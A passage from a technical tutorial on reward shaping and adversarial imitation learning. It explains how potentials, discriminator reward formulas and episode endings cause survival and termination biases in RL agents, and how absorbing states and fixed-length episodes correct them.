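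In the last column, both exits have the same potential, but the agent reaches the pit after two steps and the goal after ten, so discounting reduces the potential at the goal more. Once the shared potential is above about 12, ending in the pit gives the higher return. This is a termination bias, and a negative potential at both exits would create a survival bias instead. Grześ shows that a shared non-zero potential is safe when γ is exactly 1.

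In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.10. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping term on the last step, but later showed that this only moves the problem back by one state. Without that term, a potential of 5 in cell 1 of the corridor would make walking into the pit worth 4.95. Keeping the last shaping term and setting the final state's potential to zero fixes the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

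A time limit also ends an episode, so Grześ applies the same rule to the state the agent is in when time runs out. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

This mistake is likely and hard to notice when the potential is based on demonstrations. Successful demonstrations end at the goal, so a potential that measures similarity to them is high there. If the programmer leaves that high value in place when the episode ends, it acts as a second reward for reaching the goal. The agent may well succeed more often, and the researcher may credit the demonstrations. Some of the demonstrations used to test D-Shape stopped in the wrong place. With demonstrations like these, the same mistake would reward the agent for stopping there if that place also ended the episode.

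### Potentials that depend on the action

A demonstration shows which actions to take as well as which states to visit, so the potential can be defined over state-action pairs, as Brys and colleagues did. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The terms still telescope, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state.

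In cell 11 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 1, while stepping left and then walking back to the goal is worth 0.98. Suppose the designer gives the demonstrated step to the right a potential of 0.5 and the step to the left a potential of 0. Once the agent has learned the shaped values, right is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and left is still worth 0.98. The agent steps left because the potential meant to encourage the demonstrated action has lowered its learned value.

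Adding Φ(s, a) back to the estimates whenever the agent chooses an action corrects this. The value of right returns to 1 and the value of left to 0.98. The fix is easy with a table of Q-values, but a programmer who treats shaping only as a change to the reward has no reason to modify the code that selects actions.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to update the potential during training, for example because a model of the demonstrator's reward is still improving. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this can be done without changing the goal, provided the agent subtracts, on leaving a state, the same potential that it added on arriving, even if the potential has changed in between. The shaping reward is then F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential at the time the agent reached s.

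Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent gains 0.99 by stepping from A to B. Before it leaves B, an update lowers B's potential to 0.4. If the program uses only the newest potential, the agent loses 0.4 when it steps back to A, or 0.396 after discounting, so it has a net gain of 0.594 for returning to where it started. If the program used B's old potential for the step back, the net gain would be zero.

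Some potential functions are fixed even though they appear to change. D-Shape's temporary goal changes at every step, but the goal is part of the state, so the function stays the same. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction more generally, between shaping rules that training revises and fixed rules whose inputs change.

The problem is harder with a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that many modern algorithms sample repeatedly. If the buffer stores rewards with the shaping term already added, a single batch can mix terms from many versions of the potential. These terms don't cancel, because the step into a state and the step out of it may use different versions. The program can instead store the task reward and compute the shaping term from the current potential each time it draws a sample. Each batch is then consistent, but the agent's estimates still contain an offset from the old potential,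 which it has to unlearn. If the potential changes often, the estimates might never catch up. Bahrpeyma finds little existing theory on how changing shaping terms interact with replay, neural networks and estimates that the agent updates from other estimates. For now, the cautious choice is to compute a potential from the demonstrations before training and keep it fixed.

### Converting arbitrary advice

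People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to assign potentials to states. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential during training. Call the advice reward A(s, a). Their method learns a potential that satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so once the potential has settled, the shaping term equals the advice. They argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent could choose actions from its shaped estimates without correcting them, and the best policy would stay the same.

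That can't be right for all advice, because then any reward at all could be added to a task without changing the best policy, including the bonus that keeps the corridor agent away from its goal. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The agent's estimates are off by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one, so starting the potential at zero doesn't remove the bias.

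The original experiments hadn't revealed the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a grid of four cells and rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent using the original method failed to settle on the best policy, even with much more random exploration. An agent that added the current potential back when choosing actions found the best policy.

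Another problem with the corrected version was that the agent learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative. The agent has already learned from shaping terms that used earlier, less negative potentials, but the correction uses the latest one. The correction therefore takes away more than the advice added, which discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

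Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns one set of estimates from the task reward and another from the advice. When choosing actions, it multiplies the advice estimates by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0, then adds them to the task estimates. Once the weight reaches 0, the agent acts on the task estimates alone, so bad advice can't affect its final behavior, given enough further training. In the experiments, good advice sped up learning on the four-cell grid, a 20×20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and bad advice on the small grid did no lasting harm.

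The designer still has to decide how fast the weight should fall. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several schedules and kept the best for each case, which was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who hasn't tested the demonstrations wouldn't know which schedule to pick.

### Limiting the bonus action by action

A bonus that fades to nothing poorly suits tasks in which the agent needs guidance for most of its training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent can play for a very long time without scoring. Their bonus rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and didn't come from demonstrations, but the methods they tested accept a bonus from any source.

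The researchers gave the fading method a schedule that reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. The agent never scored a point with an older method from some of the same researchers, which subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode so that they add up to zero. Because the subtraction comes so late, it has to be large enough to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it would be about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses.

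Their new method lets the agent keep as much of each bonus as it can without changing which actions are best. It relies on separate estimates for the task reward and for the bonus. Let V be the current state's value under the task reward and Q the value of the action the agent took. Let W and W′ be the values of the current and next states under the bonus, and let F be the bonus for this step. The method computes

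Δ = (V − Q) + (W − γW′) − F

which is the change to the bonus that would make the action look exactly as good overall as the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If the action is worse than usual for the task (Q < V) but the bonus makes it look as good or better, the method lowers the bonus by slightly more than the excess. If the action is at least as good as usual for the task but looks worse overall, the method raises the bonus by Δ. Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone.

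Suppose the corridor agent already walks straight to the goal, and someone adds a bonus of 0.1 for stepping left from cell 11. Under the task reward, the state is worth 1 and the step left is worth 0.98. There are no other bonuses, so Δ = 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08. The method cuts the bonus to just under 0.02, which still rewards the agent for stepping left but is too small to make it prefer that step. A state potential could not produce this result, because it would shift the values of both actions equally.

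Forbes and colleagues prove that the method preserves the best policies if the estimates are accurate and training doesn't settle on a policy that one obvious change of action would improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases the adjustments in gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038), and all the versions clearly outperformed the fading method. The advantage over the unmodified bonus comes from a single game and is only moderately certain. A team with demonstrations and a fixed, state-based potential has little reason to switch, since the older theorem doesn't depend on accurate estimates.

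### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares policies only after learning has finished. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster or behave the same way during learning, and designers often stop training well before learning is finished.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's initial Q-values are too low or too high. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25×25 grid the ideal potential, which is the best possible return from each cell. When its Q-values started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at −1 or 1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too low, almost any action turns out better than expected, so the agent keeps repeating whatever it tried first. If they start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all many times.

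The first time an agent tries an action, its estimate of the action's value rises only if the step's total reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. Müller and Kudenko therefore suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward for each step between non-final states by b, and the designer can choose b so that steps towards higher potential raise the estimates and other steps lower them. In another grid world, where only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the task within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting estimates.

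The constant causes a problem at the end of the episode, where the potential must still be zero. With a task reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of 0, the right b is 1, which lowers the potential of every non-final state by 20. Any step that ends the episode then gives a reward of about 20, even if the agent has only run out of time. In theory this does not change how policies rank, since every policy's return shifts by the same amount. But in Müller and Kudenko's experiment, the agent learned very quickly in some runs, while in others it kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned the task within the 250,000 steps.

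The same constant also mattered for agents that used neural networks, even though the best policy is the same for every value of b. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, only b = 0 and b = 1 produced policies that reliably reached the goal, and b = 1 gave the most reliable results. In Cart Pole, a balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping, but those with b above zero learned almost nothing.

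## Turning a discriminator's score into a reward

Potential-based shaping adds to a task reward without changing which policies are optimal, but many designers have no task reward, only recorded demonstrations. If they use adversarial imitation learning, they must choose a formula that turns the discriminator's score into a reward. The formula is usually one line of code, but the sign of that reward can determine whether the agent ever finishes the task.

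### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL for short. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment for a while, and the program records each state and action.
2. The program trains the discriminator to tell these records from the demonstrations, giving both sets equal weight. The discriminator outputs D(s, a), the probability that a state and action come from the demonstrations.
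3. The reward formula turns D into a reward for each of the agent's steps.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward.

As the agent improves, the remaining differences between its behavior and the demonstrations get subtler, and the reward keeps changing. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that separates its images from real ones. The generator learns directly from the classifier's gradients, but an agent can't, because its actions pass through an environment that the program can't differentiate. The classifier's output has to become a reward instead. This makes episode length matter, which it doesn't for a generator that produces one image at a time.

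GAIL needs few demonstrations. On simulated robots such as a walking humanoid, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of how many demonstrations Ho and Ermon gave it. They define D as the probability that a pair comes from the agent, which is the reverse of the definition used here, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.

### What the best discriminator computes

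Let ρᴱ be the expert's occupancy and ρ the agent's, both scaled to add up to 1, so that each gives the share of steps spent on a state-action pair. For any one pair, the best discriminator chooses D to maximise

ρᴱ log D + ρ log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression is zero where ρᴱ/D = ρ/(1 − D), which gives D = ρᴱ/(ρᴱ + ρ). Rearranging, as Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) do in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gives

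log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρᴱ/ρ)

The left side is the discriminator's *logit*, the number a classifier network produces before converting it to a probability. So the logit of a perfect discriminator is the log of the ratio of expert to agent occupancy. If the expert and the agent spend the same share of their steps on a pair, D is 1/2 and the logit is 0. If the expert's share is twice the agent's, D is 2/3 and the logit is 0.69.

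A real discriminator only approximates this ratio. Even a perfect one compares shares of steps rather than numbers of steps, so it can't directly penalise an agent for taking too long.

### Four formulas

The table lists the four common reward formulas and the reward each gives at three values of D. Logarithms are natural, and h is the logit.

| Reward formula | Short name | Range | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence it minimises |
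|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | GAIL-heuristic | always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | one with no name |
| log D − log(1 − D) | AIRL | any number | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | reverse KL |
| −h·eʰ | FAIRL | at most 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 | forward KL |

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio. The reverse version averages log(ρ/ρᴱ) over the agent's steps, so it is largest when the agent does things the expert never does. The forward version averages log(ρᴱ/ρ) over the expert's steps, so it is largest when the agent leaves out things the expert does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and has an upper limit.

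In AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), the reward is log(ρᴱ/ρ). Its average over the agent's steps is minus the reverse KL divergence, so raising the average reward lowers the divergence.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) introduced FAIRL. The factor eʰ equals ρᴱ/ρ, so weighting the agent's steps by it turns their average into an average over the expert's steps. The resulting reward peaks when the agent takes a step about 2.7 times as often as the expert, at D = 0.27, and drops steeply for steps the expert takes more often than the agent. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the agent first spreads out beyond the expert's behaviour and then closes in on it.

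An algorithm's name is a less reliable guide to its reward than the formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues write GAIL's reward as log D, which is always negative, with D as the probability of expert data. In that notation, Ho and Ermon's original reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, call log D a natural choice that they hadn't seen in the literature. A paper that says only that it used GAIL may therefore have used either reward.

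### The assumption of equal length

The divergence argument is about the average reward per step, but reinforcement learning maximises the total over an episode. Ghasemipour and colleagues connect the two with an identity that holds if every episode has the same length T:

expected total reward = T × average reward per step

The identity also holds, with a different constant, for endless discounted episodes and for episodes that end with a fixed probability at each step. In all these cases the agent can't change the constant, so maximising the total also maximises the average.

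If the agent can change T, this no longer follows. Suppose one policy resembles the expert's and averages a reward of −0.5 per step over ten steps, for a total of −5. Another resembles it much less and averages −2 per step, but ends the episode after two steps, for a total of −4. The second policy has the higher return even though it diverges more from the expert's.

The assumption also conceals the effect of adding a constant to the reward. When Chirra and colleagues derive the GAIL reward from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, they get −log(1 − D) − log 2, then drop the log 2 because it is a constant. This adds 0.69 to the reward at every step, so a reward that could have either sign becomes always positive. The change is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but not otherwise. The sign that causes the trouble therefore depends on the choice of constant as well as the divergence.

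Ghasemipour and colleagues tested their formulas on four simulated robots. For three of them (Ant, Walker and Hopper), the episode normally ends when the robot falls over, so the theory doesn't quite fit the usual benchmarks.

### How a loop can earn more than the demonstration

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows survival bias in a task with three states. The expert steps from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1.

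Suppose the agent goes back once before finishing, so it takes the steps 1→2, 2→1, 1→2 and 2→goal. The best discriminator works out as follows:

| Step | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The route with the loop has a return of 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44. Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which scales both returns by the same factor and doesn't change which is larger.

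The discriminator here is perfect and gives the backward step the lowest possible score, but this formula's lowest reward is zero. The agent therefore gets no penalty for stepping back, and it can then collect the reward for 1→2 a second time. Finishing immediately would be better only if the reward for 1→2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, or if γ were below about 0.73.

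Training the discriminator further barely helps. However many times the agent loops, exactly half its steps are 1→2, so D stays at 1/2 for that step and its reward stays at 0.69. The reward for finishing rises as finishing becomes rarer, but only as the logarithm of the number of loops. Looping forever is worth about 34 to an agent in state 2, and the agent would have to loop roughly a million billion times per episode before the reward for finishing exceeded that. In practice, the reward can't get that high because programmers often limit the logits. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for example, cap theirs at 10, which would cap this reward at about 10 too.

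Restoring the missing log 2 reverses the result. The expert's route then has a return of 0.40 and the loop has a return of −0.29, because the backward step now has a reward of −0.69. But the same constant would make most rewards negative early in training, when the discriminator gives most of the agent's steps low scores, which leads to the opposite bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found survival bias in a more realistic task. A simulated robot arm had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block up against another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and the default reward of zero after the episode ended, the agent failed completely. It learned from the same noisy recordings once the reward for the end of the episode was learned too, so the recordings weren't the cause of the failure.

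Newer methods can still have this problem. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that robots may never finish manipulation tasks if their learned rewards are positive, because finishing cuts off the reward. The remedy it describes is to subtract the largest possible reward from the reward at every step, so that all rewards are negative. As the corridor example with the pit showed, this is safe only when success is the only way to end the episode.

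### How a quick failure can cost less than success

To see termination bias in the corridor, suppose there is no discounting and the agent has already learned to move much like the expert. The discriminator gives D = 0.5 to ordinary steps and D = 0.01 only to the step into the pit. With log D as the reward, each ordinary step has a reward of −0.69 and the step into the pit has a reward of −4.61. Walking to the goal takes ten ordinary steps, for a total of −6.93. Walking into the pit takes one ordinary step and then the step into the pit, for a total of −5.30, so the agent gets a higher total reward by walking into the pit.

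The next table adds the other formulas and an earlier stage of training, when ordinary steps have D = 0.1 because the agent's behaviour is still easy to recognise.

| Reward formula | Goal, ordinary D = 0.5 | Pit, ordinary D = 0.5 | Goal, ordinary D = 0.1 | Pit, ordinary D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.93 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| log D | −6.93 | −5.30 | −23.03 | −6.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −4.60 | −21.97 | −6.79 |
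| FAIRL | 0 | 0.05 | 2.44 | 0.29 |

Under log D, the route to the pit earns more total reward than the route to the goal at both stages. This depends partly on distance. If the discriminator also gave 0.01 to the first step towards the pit, that route would total −9.21 and the route to the goal would earn more. In a corridor where the goal was 14 or more steps away, the pit route would again earn more. A better discriminator therefore makes the problem rarer but does not remove it, because in a long enough task success can always earn less than a quick failure.

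Under −log(1 − D), reaching the goal gives a higher return than falling into the pit at both stages, but pacing can give a higher return than reaching the goal, as it did in the three-state task. FAIRL is harder to predict. Its rewards for ordinary steps are positive early in training, so the agent gains by staying in the episode. Once those steps reach D = 0.5, their reward is zero, and the small positive reward for the step into the pit makes the pit very slightly better.

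The AIRL formula looks like a natural compromise because its reward can be positive or negative. Jena and colleagues call such formulas unbiased. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) supports the idea with an ideal discriminator that gives +R for every expert action and −R for every other action. In the corridor, walking to the goal would then earn 10R and walking into the pit −2R. An agent that paced could never collect more than 9R, because every step back would cancel a step forward.

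However, this argument assumes that the discriminator rewards expert actions equally throughout training. The reward depends on how often the agent takes those actions, and it is usually negative at first. In the table, the AIRL formula gives the goal a higher return than the pit when ordinary steps have D = 0.5. With D = 0.1, the pit has the higher return, at −6.79 compared with −21.97 for ten steps to the goal.

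The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the negative sign follows from the mathematics. With a perfect discriminator, the average AIRL reward over the agent's own steps is minus the reverse KL divergence, so it stays below zero until the agent matches the expert exactly. Individual steps still earn a positive reward if the expert takes them more often than the agent. In the corridor, these would include the later steps towards the goal, but an agent that falls into the pit after two steps rarely reaches them.

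Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same pattern in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative, and it commonly learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* also warns that heavy penalties can lead an agent to end an episode quickly when there are several ways to end it.

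Chirra and colleagues found results that fit this account. On simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games where they let episodes vary in length, AIRL and log D both did poorly. The researchers think the mostly negative rewards led agents to end games early. This is plausible, though the games differ from the robots in many other ways.

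### A reward that needs no demonstrations

When imitation succeeds, the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrations, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as *f-IRL* (2020) points out. Every step then earns 0.69 under −log(1 − D), −0.69 under log D, and zero under the other two formulas. The reward at the end of successful training therefore contains no information about the task, though −log(1 − D) still favours long episodes and log D short ones.

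Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent learns from such a reward alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained an agent on −log(1 − D) in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent received 0.69 per step whatever it did and saw no demonstrations. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed their behavioural cloning agent, which had learned from demonstrations. Jena and colleagues ran the corresponding control with a constant negative reward.

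Hopper's task reward includes one point for each step the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stayed upright without going anywhere would score about 1,000. The comparison with cloning is less impressive than it sounds, because cloning results vary. With four demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues' cloned policy scored 1,435 on Hopper when it always took its most probable action and 764 when it sampled its actions at random from its probabilities.

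Ending an episode can also influence an agent's behaviour when the added reward is zero. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned an existing policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop. A stop ended the episode but carried no penalty. The policy still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. When stopped, the policy lost all the other rewards it could have collected later, and this loss outweighed the incentive to stay close to its original behaviour.

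### Reading published results

These controls change how much we can conclude from a high score. If a method reaches 90% of expert performance on Hopper, a constant reward could account for roughly the first third. A paper that reports only the final score doesn't separate that part from what the agent learned from the demonstrations. Running the same algorithm with D fixed at 0.5 would separate them, but it requires one more set of training runs.

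Reward bias can also distort comparisons between methods. When two programs differ only in the sign of their rewards, one can appear to be the better imitation algorithm on one task and the worse one on another. Orsini and colleagues concluded from a large comparison that reward bias was responsible for much of the learning when −log(1 − D) did well in tasks with variable-length episodes and the default ending.

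The documentation of imitation, a software library of imitation learning algorithms, argues that an algorithm can solve Mountain Car or the balancing task Cart Pole by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Designers had the task in mind when they wrote the rules that end an episode, so those rules already reveal much of what the agent should do. Correcting the bias lets every algorithm exploit this information equally, but doesn't remove the information.

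By default, the library therefore does not train GAIL or AIRL on tasks with variable-length episodes, and its developers recommend testing on fixed-length ones. This is good advice for comparing algorithms, but less useful to someone whose real task ends when the robot succeeds or breaks something. The developers allow some exceptions, such as tasks where the ending reveals little of what the agent has to learn. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, staying upright is only a small part of the problem. Even then, they ask researchers to disclose prominently that the ending gives the agent extra information.

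## Correcting the reward at the end of an episode

Survival bias and termination bias both arise because the agent implicitly receives zero reward at every step after an episode ends. A designer who writes a reward by hand can work out in advance whether that zero will be better or worse for the agent than continuing the episode. When a discriminator supplies the reward, the other rewards change during training while the zero stays fixed.

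Designers have tried four corrections: giving the ended episode its own reward, using a reward formula that can be positive or negative, preventing episodes from ending early, and adding a constant to every step. Which of these will work depends largely on how many different ways an episode can end and whether the simulator can keep running afterwards.

### A learned reward for having finished

Kostrikov and colleagues turn the silent zero into a learned reward. Their program adds one number to the description of every state, which is 0 while the episode is running and 1 once it has ended. In the absorbing state, all the other numbers are 0. The last step of each finished episode now leads into this state, and the program stores one further step from the absorbing state to itself. It does the same to the demonstrations. The discriminator then scores the absorbing state like any other, and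 the reward formula turns the score into a reward, here called rₐ. Seen from the last real step, the return is

r(last step) + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = r(last step) + γrₐ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on rₐ is 99, so a learned reward of 0.1 for having finished is worth 9.9.

Suppose the discriminator in the corridor has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 per step. Under the default ending, the return is 6.6 for walking to the goal, 1.4 for walking into the pit and 69.3 for pacing. If the absorbing state also gives 0.69 per step, the return is 69.3 in all three cases and no longer depends on the length of the episode.

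The learned reward also discourages episodes of the wrong length. If an agent always walks straight into the pit, the program stores three steps for each of its episodes and eleven for each demonstration, with one step of each in the absorbing state. A perfect discriminator compares 1/3 with 1/11 and gives the absorbing state D = 0.21. The AIRL formula converts this to a reward of −1.30, which makes finishing worth about −129. If an agent paces and seldom finishes, the absorbing state is rarer in its data than in the demonstrations, so the reward for finishing becomes positive.

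Kostrikov and colleagues used the learning algorithm to estimate the value of the absorbing state one step at a time. They also tried adding γrₐ / (1 − γ) directly to the return, which is mathematically the same, and found it much less stable. They don't explain why, but a likely reason seems to be that, with γ = 0.99, this term multiplies every small change in the discriminator's score by 99.

The best evidence for the correction comes from the simulated robot arm in the previous section, which learned from its 600 human demonstrations once the absorbing state had a learned reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the AIRL formula needed the correction too.

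Removing a bias can also lower an agent's score. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) compared GAIL with and without the absorbing-state correction on Atari games. In Breakout and Space Invaders the player has several lives, and the program signalled an ending each time the agent lost one, so a reward that was always positive encouraged the agent not to lose lives. Uncorrected GAIL beat the paper's new method on Breakout and roughly tied with it on Space Invaders. Corrected GAIL lost to the new method on both, so someone judging by these two games alone would have rejected the correction.

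### When there are several ways to end

A weakness of the absorbing state is that it doesn't record how the episode ended. In the corridor, its description is a row of zeros and a one whether the agent reached the goal or fell into the pit. The reward for having finished therefore can't depend on how the agent finished, and only the reward for the step into the pit can reflect the difference.

That difference is small compared with the rest of the return. Suppose D is 0.5 for ordinary steps and for the absorbing state, and 0.01 for the step into the pit. Under −log(1 − D), walking to the goal gives a return of 69.3 and walking into the pit gives 68.6. The goal's return is only about 1% higher, so noise in a learning algorithm's estimates could easily hide the difference.

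Jena and colleagues made this objection in general terms and tested it in five grid worlds. The first two end only when the agent succeeds. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but the agent succeeds only if it opens the red one. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. DistShift is the room with lava. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

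| Grid world | −log(1 − D) | log D | Learned absorbing reward | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The 26% in GoToDoor is close to what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. This result fits the objection well, since such an agent has learned to finish the episode but hasn't learned which door to use.

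Each figure comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the gap between 93% and 97% is about two episodes. Jena and colleagues' version of the absorbing-state method also used a different learning algorithm from the original, and it learned slowly. Unfinished training may partly explain its worse results, for instance on DoorKey, where episodes can end in only one way.

A designer could fix this weakness in the absorbing state by keeping the description of the final state instead of overwriting it with zeros. The demonstrations never include an absorbing state that records the pit, so the discriminator could give it a low score at every later step. This change requires access to the simulator's code, but Jena and colleagues point out that adding an absorbing state already does. Some simulators, and all real robots, don't allow this access.

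### Formulas that can take either sign

The last column of the table is the AIRL formula, which Jena and colleagues call a neutral reward. They start their argument for it by assuming a perfect discriminator that gives a reward R to every step the demonstrator would take and 0 to all other steps.

Consider an agent in cell 11 of the corridor. Stepping into the goal earns R and ends the episode. Stepping left and then right, over and over, earns

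0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

Looping is better when γ > 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above 0.618. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 49.7R. The length of the corridor does not affect the comparison, because the steps before cell 11 are the same for both behaviours.

Now let every step that the demonstrator would not take cost R. The same loop earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R / (1 + γ)

which is negative whatever γ is, so finishing is always better. A wrong exit loses as well, as the previous section showed for the pit.

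The argument holds only if the penalty matches the reward almost exactly, and no real discriminator matches them that closely. If the demonstrator's steps earn 1 and a step back is penalized by b, the loop is worth (γ − b) / (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, looping is worth more than finishing once b falls below 0.97. With b = 0.95 the loop is worth 2.0, twice as much as the goal. Continued training limits the damage, because an agent that loops takes the step from cell 10 to cell 11 far more often than the demonstrator did, and the discriminator then lowers that step's score.

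Early in training, the error is usually in the opposite direction. Most AIRL rewards are negative then, as the previous section showed, so an agent can earn a higher total reward by exiting quickly than by taking a long walk to the goal. The expert needed only about ten steps to reach the goal in these grid worlds, so small negative rewards added up to little. The table is therefore good evidence for the neutral formula in short tasks with several exits, but weak evidence about a robot that has to walk for a thousand steps.

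A designer can use both corrections together. The algorithm Kostrikov and colleagues published combines the AIRL formula with a learned absorbing reward.

### Episodes of fixed length

The problem disappears if nothing the agent does can end the episode. The imitation library's developers recommend using such fixed-length episodes for tests. By default, the library blocks variable-length episodes, including for learning from human preferences. It allows them for behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and so can't exploit the ending. A companion project called seals provides fixed-length versions of common robot simulations.

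Simulators end episodes early when continuing would waste time that the agent could spend practising. For example, a pole that has fallen over will stay down, so they stop simulating it. The drawback is that the stopping rule gives the agent some knowledge of the task.

In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Amanda Dsouza, writing as amy12xx, tested how well an agent could learn from this knowledge alone. The experiment removed the demonstrations from the discriminator's training, so the discriminator gave a negative reward to everything. In several flat and three-dimensional mazes, an agent that saw only images learned the task quickly from this reward, while a standard imitation method that used the demonstrations failed. When the maze also contained lava, the agent without demonstrations learned nothing useful, because ending the episode quickly no longer meant succeeding.

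Dsouza also tried truly constant rewards, which should have worked in theory but did not. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the result. The network kept training on the agent's own data, so its output may have been less uniform than it looked. For example, it may have scored unfamiliar places slightly higher than familiar ones. The failure with lava still shows that the agent learned mostly from how episodes ended.

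When a task is converted to fixed length, where the agent spends the remaining steps matters. Suppose every corridor episode lasts 200 steps and the agent stays in whichever exit it enters. An agent that falls into the pit then spends 198 steps in a place that appears in no demonstration, so the discriminator can penalise it many times. This separates the two exits far better than a shared absorbing state does.

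The designer has to extend the demonstrations in the same way, with 190 steps of standing at the goal. Otherwise the discriminator will learn that standing at the goal is typical of the agent, and the reward will penalize the agent for reaching it. After the extension, only 5% of the demonstration data shows the walk that the agent is supposed to learn, and the rest shows the expert standing still. Dsouza raises the related difficulty that the agent can still act after reaching the goal, when it isn't clear what the right action would be.

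With a real robot, a fixed length may be impossible, because nobody can usefully run the rest of an episode after something has broken.

### Time limits and true endings

Most training episodes also have a time limit, so that the agent restarts often enough to encounter varied situations. Many programs treat reaching this limit exactly like falling over.

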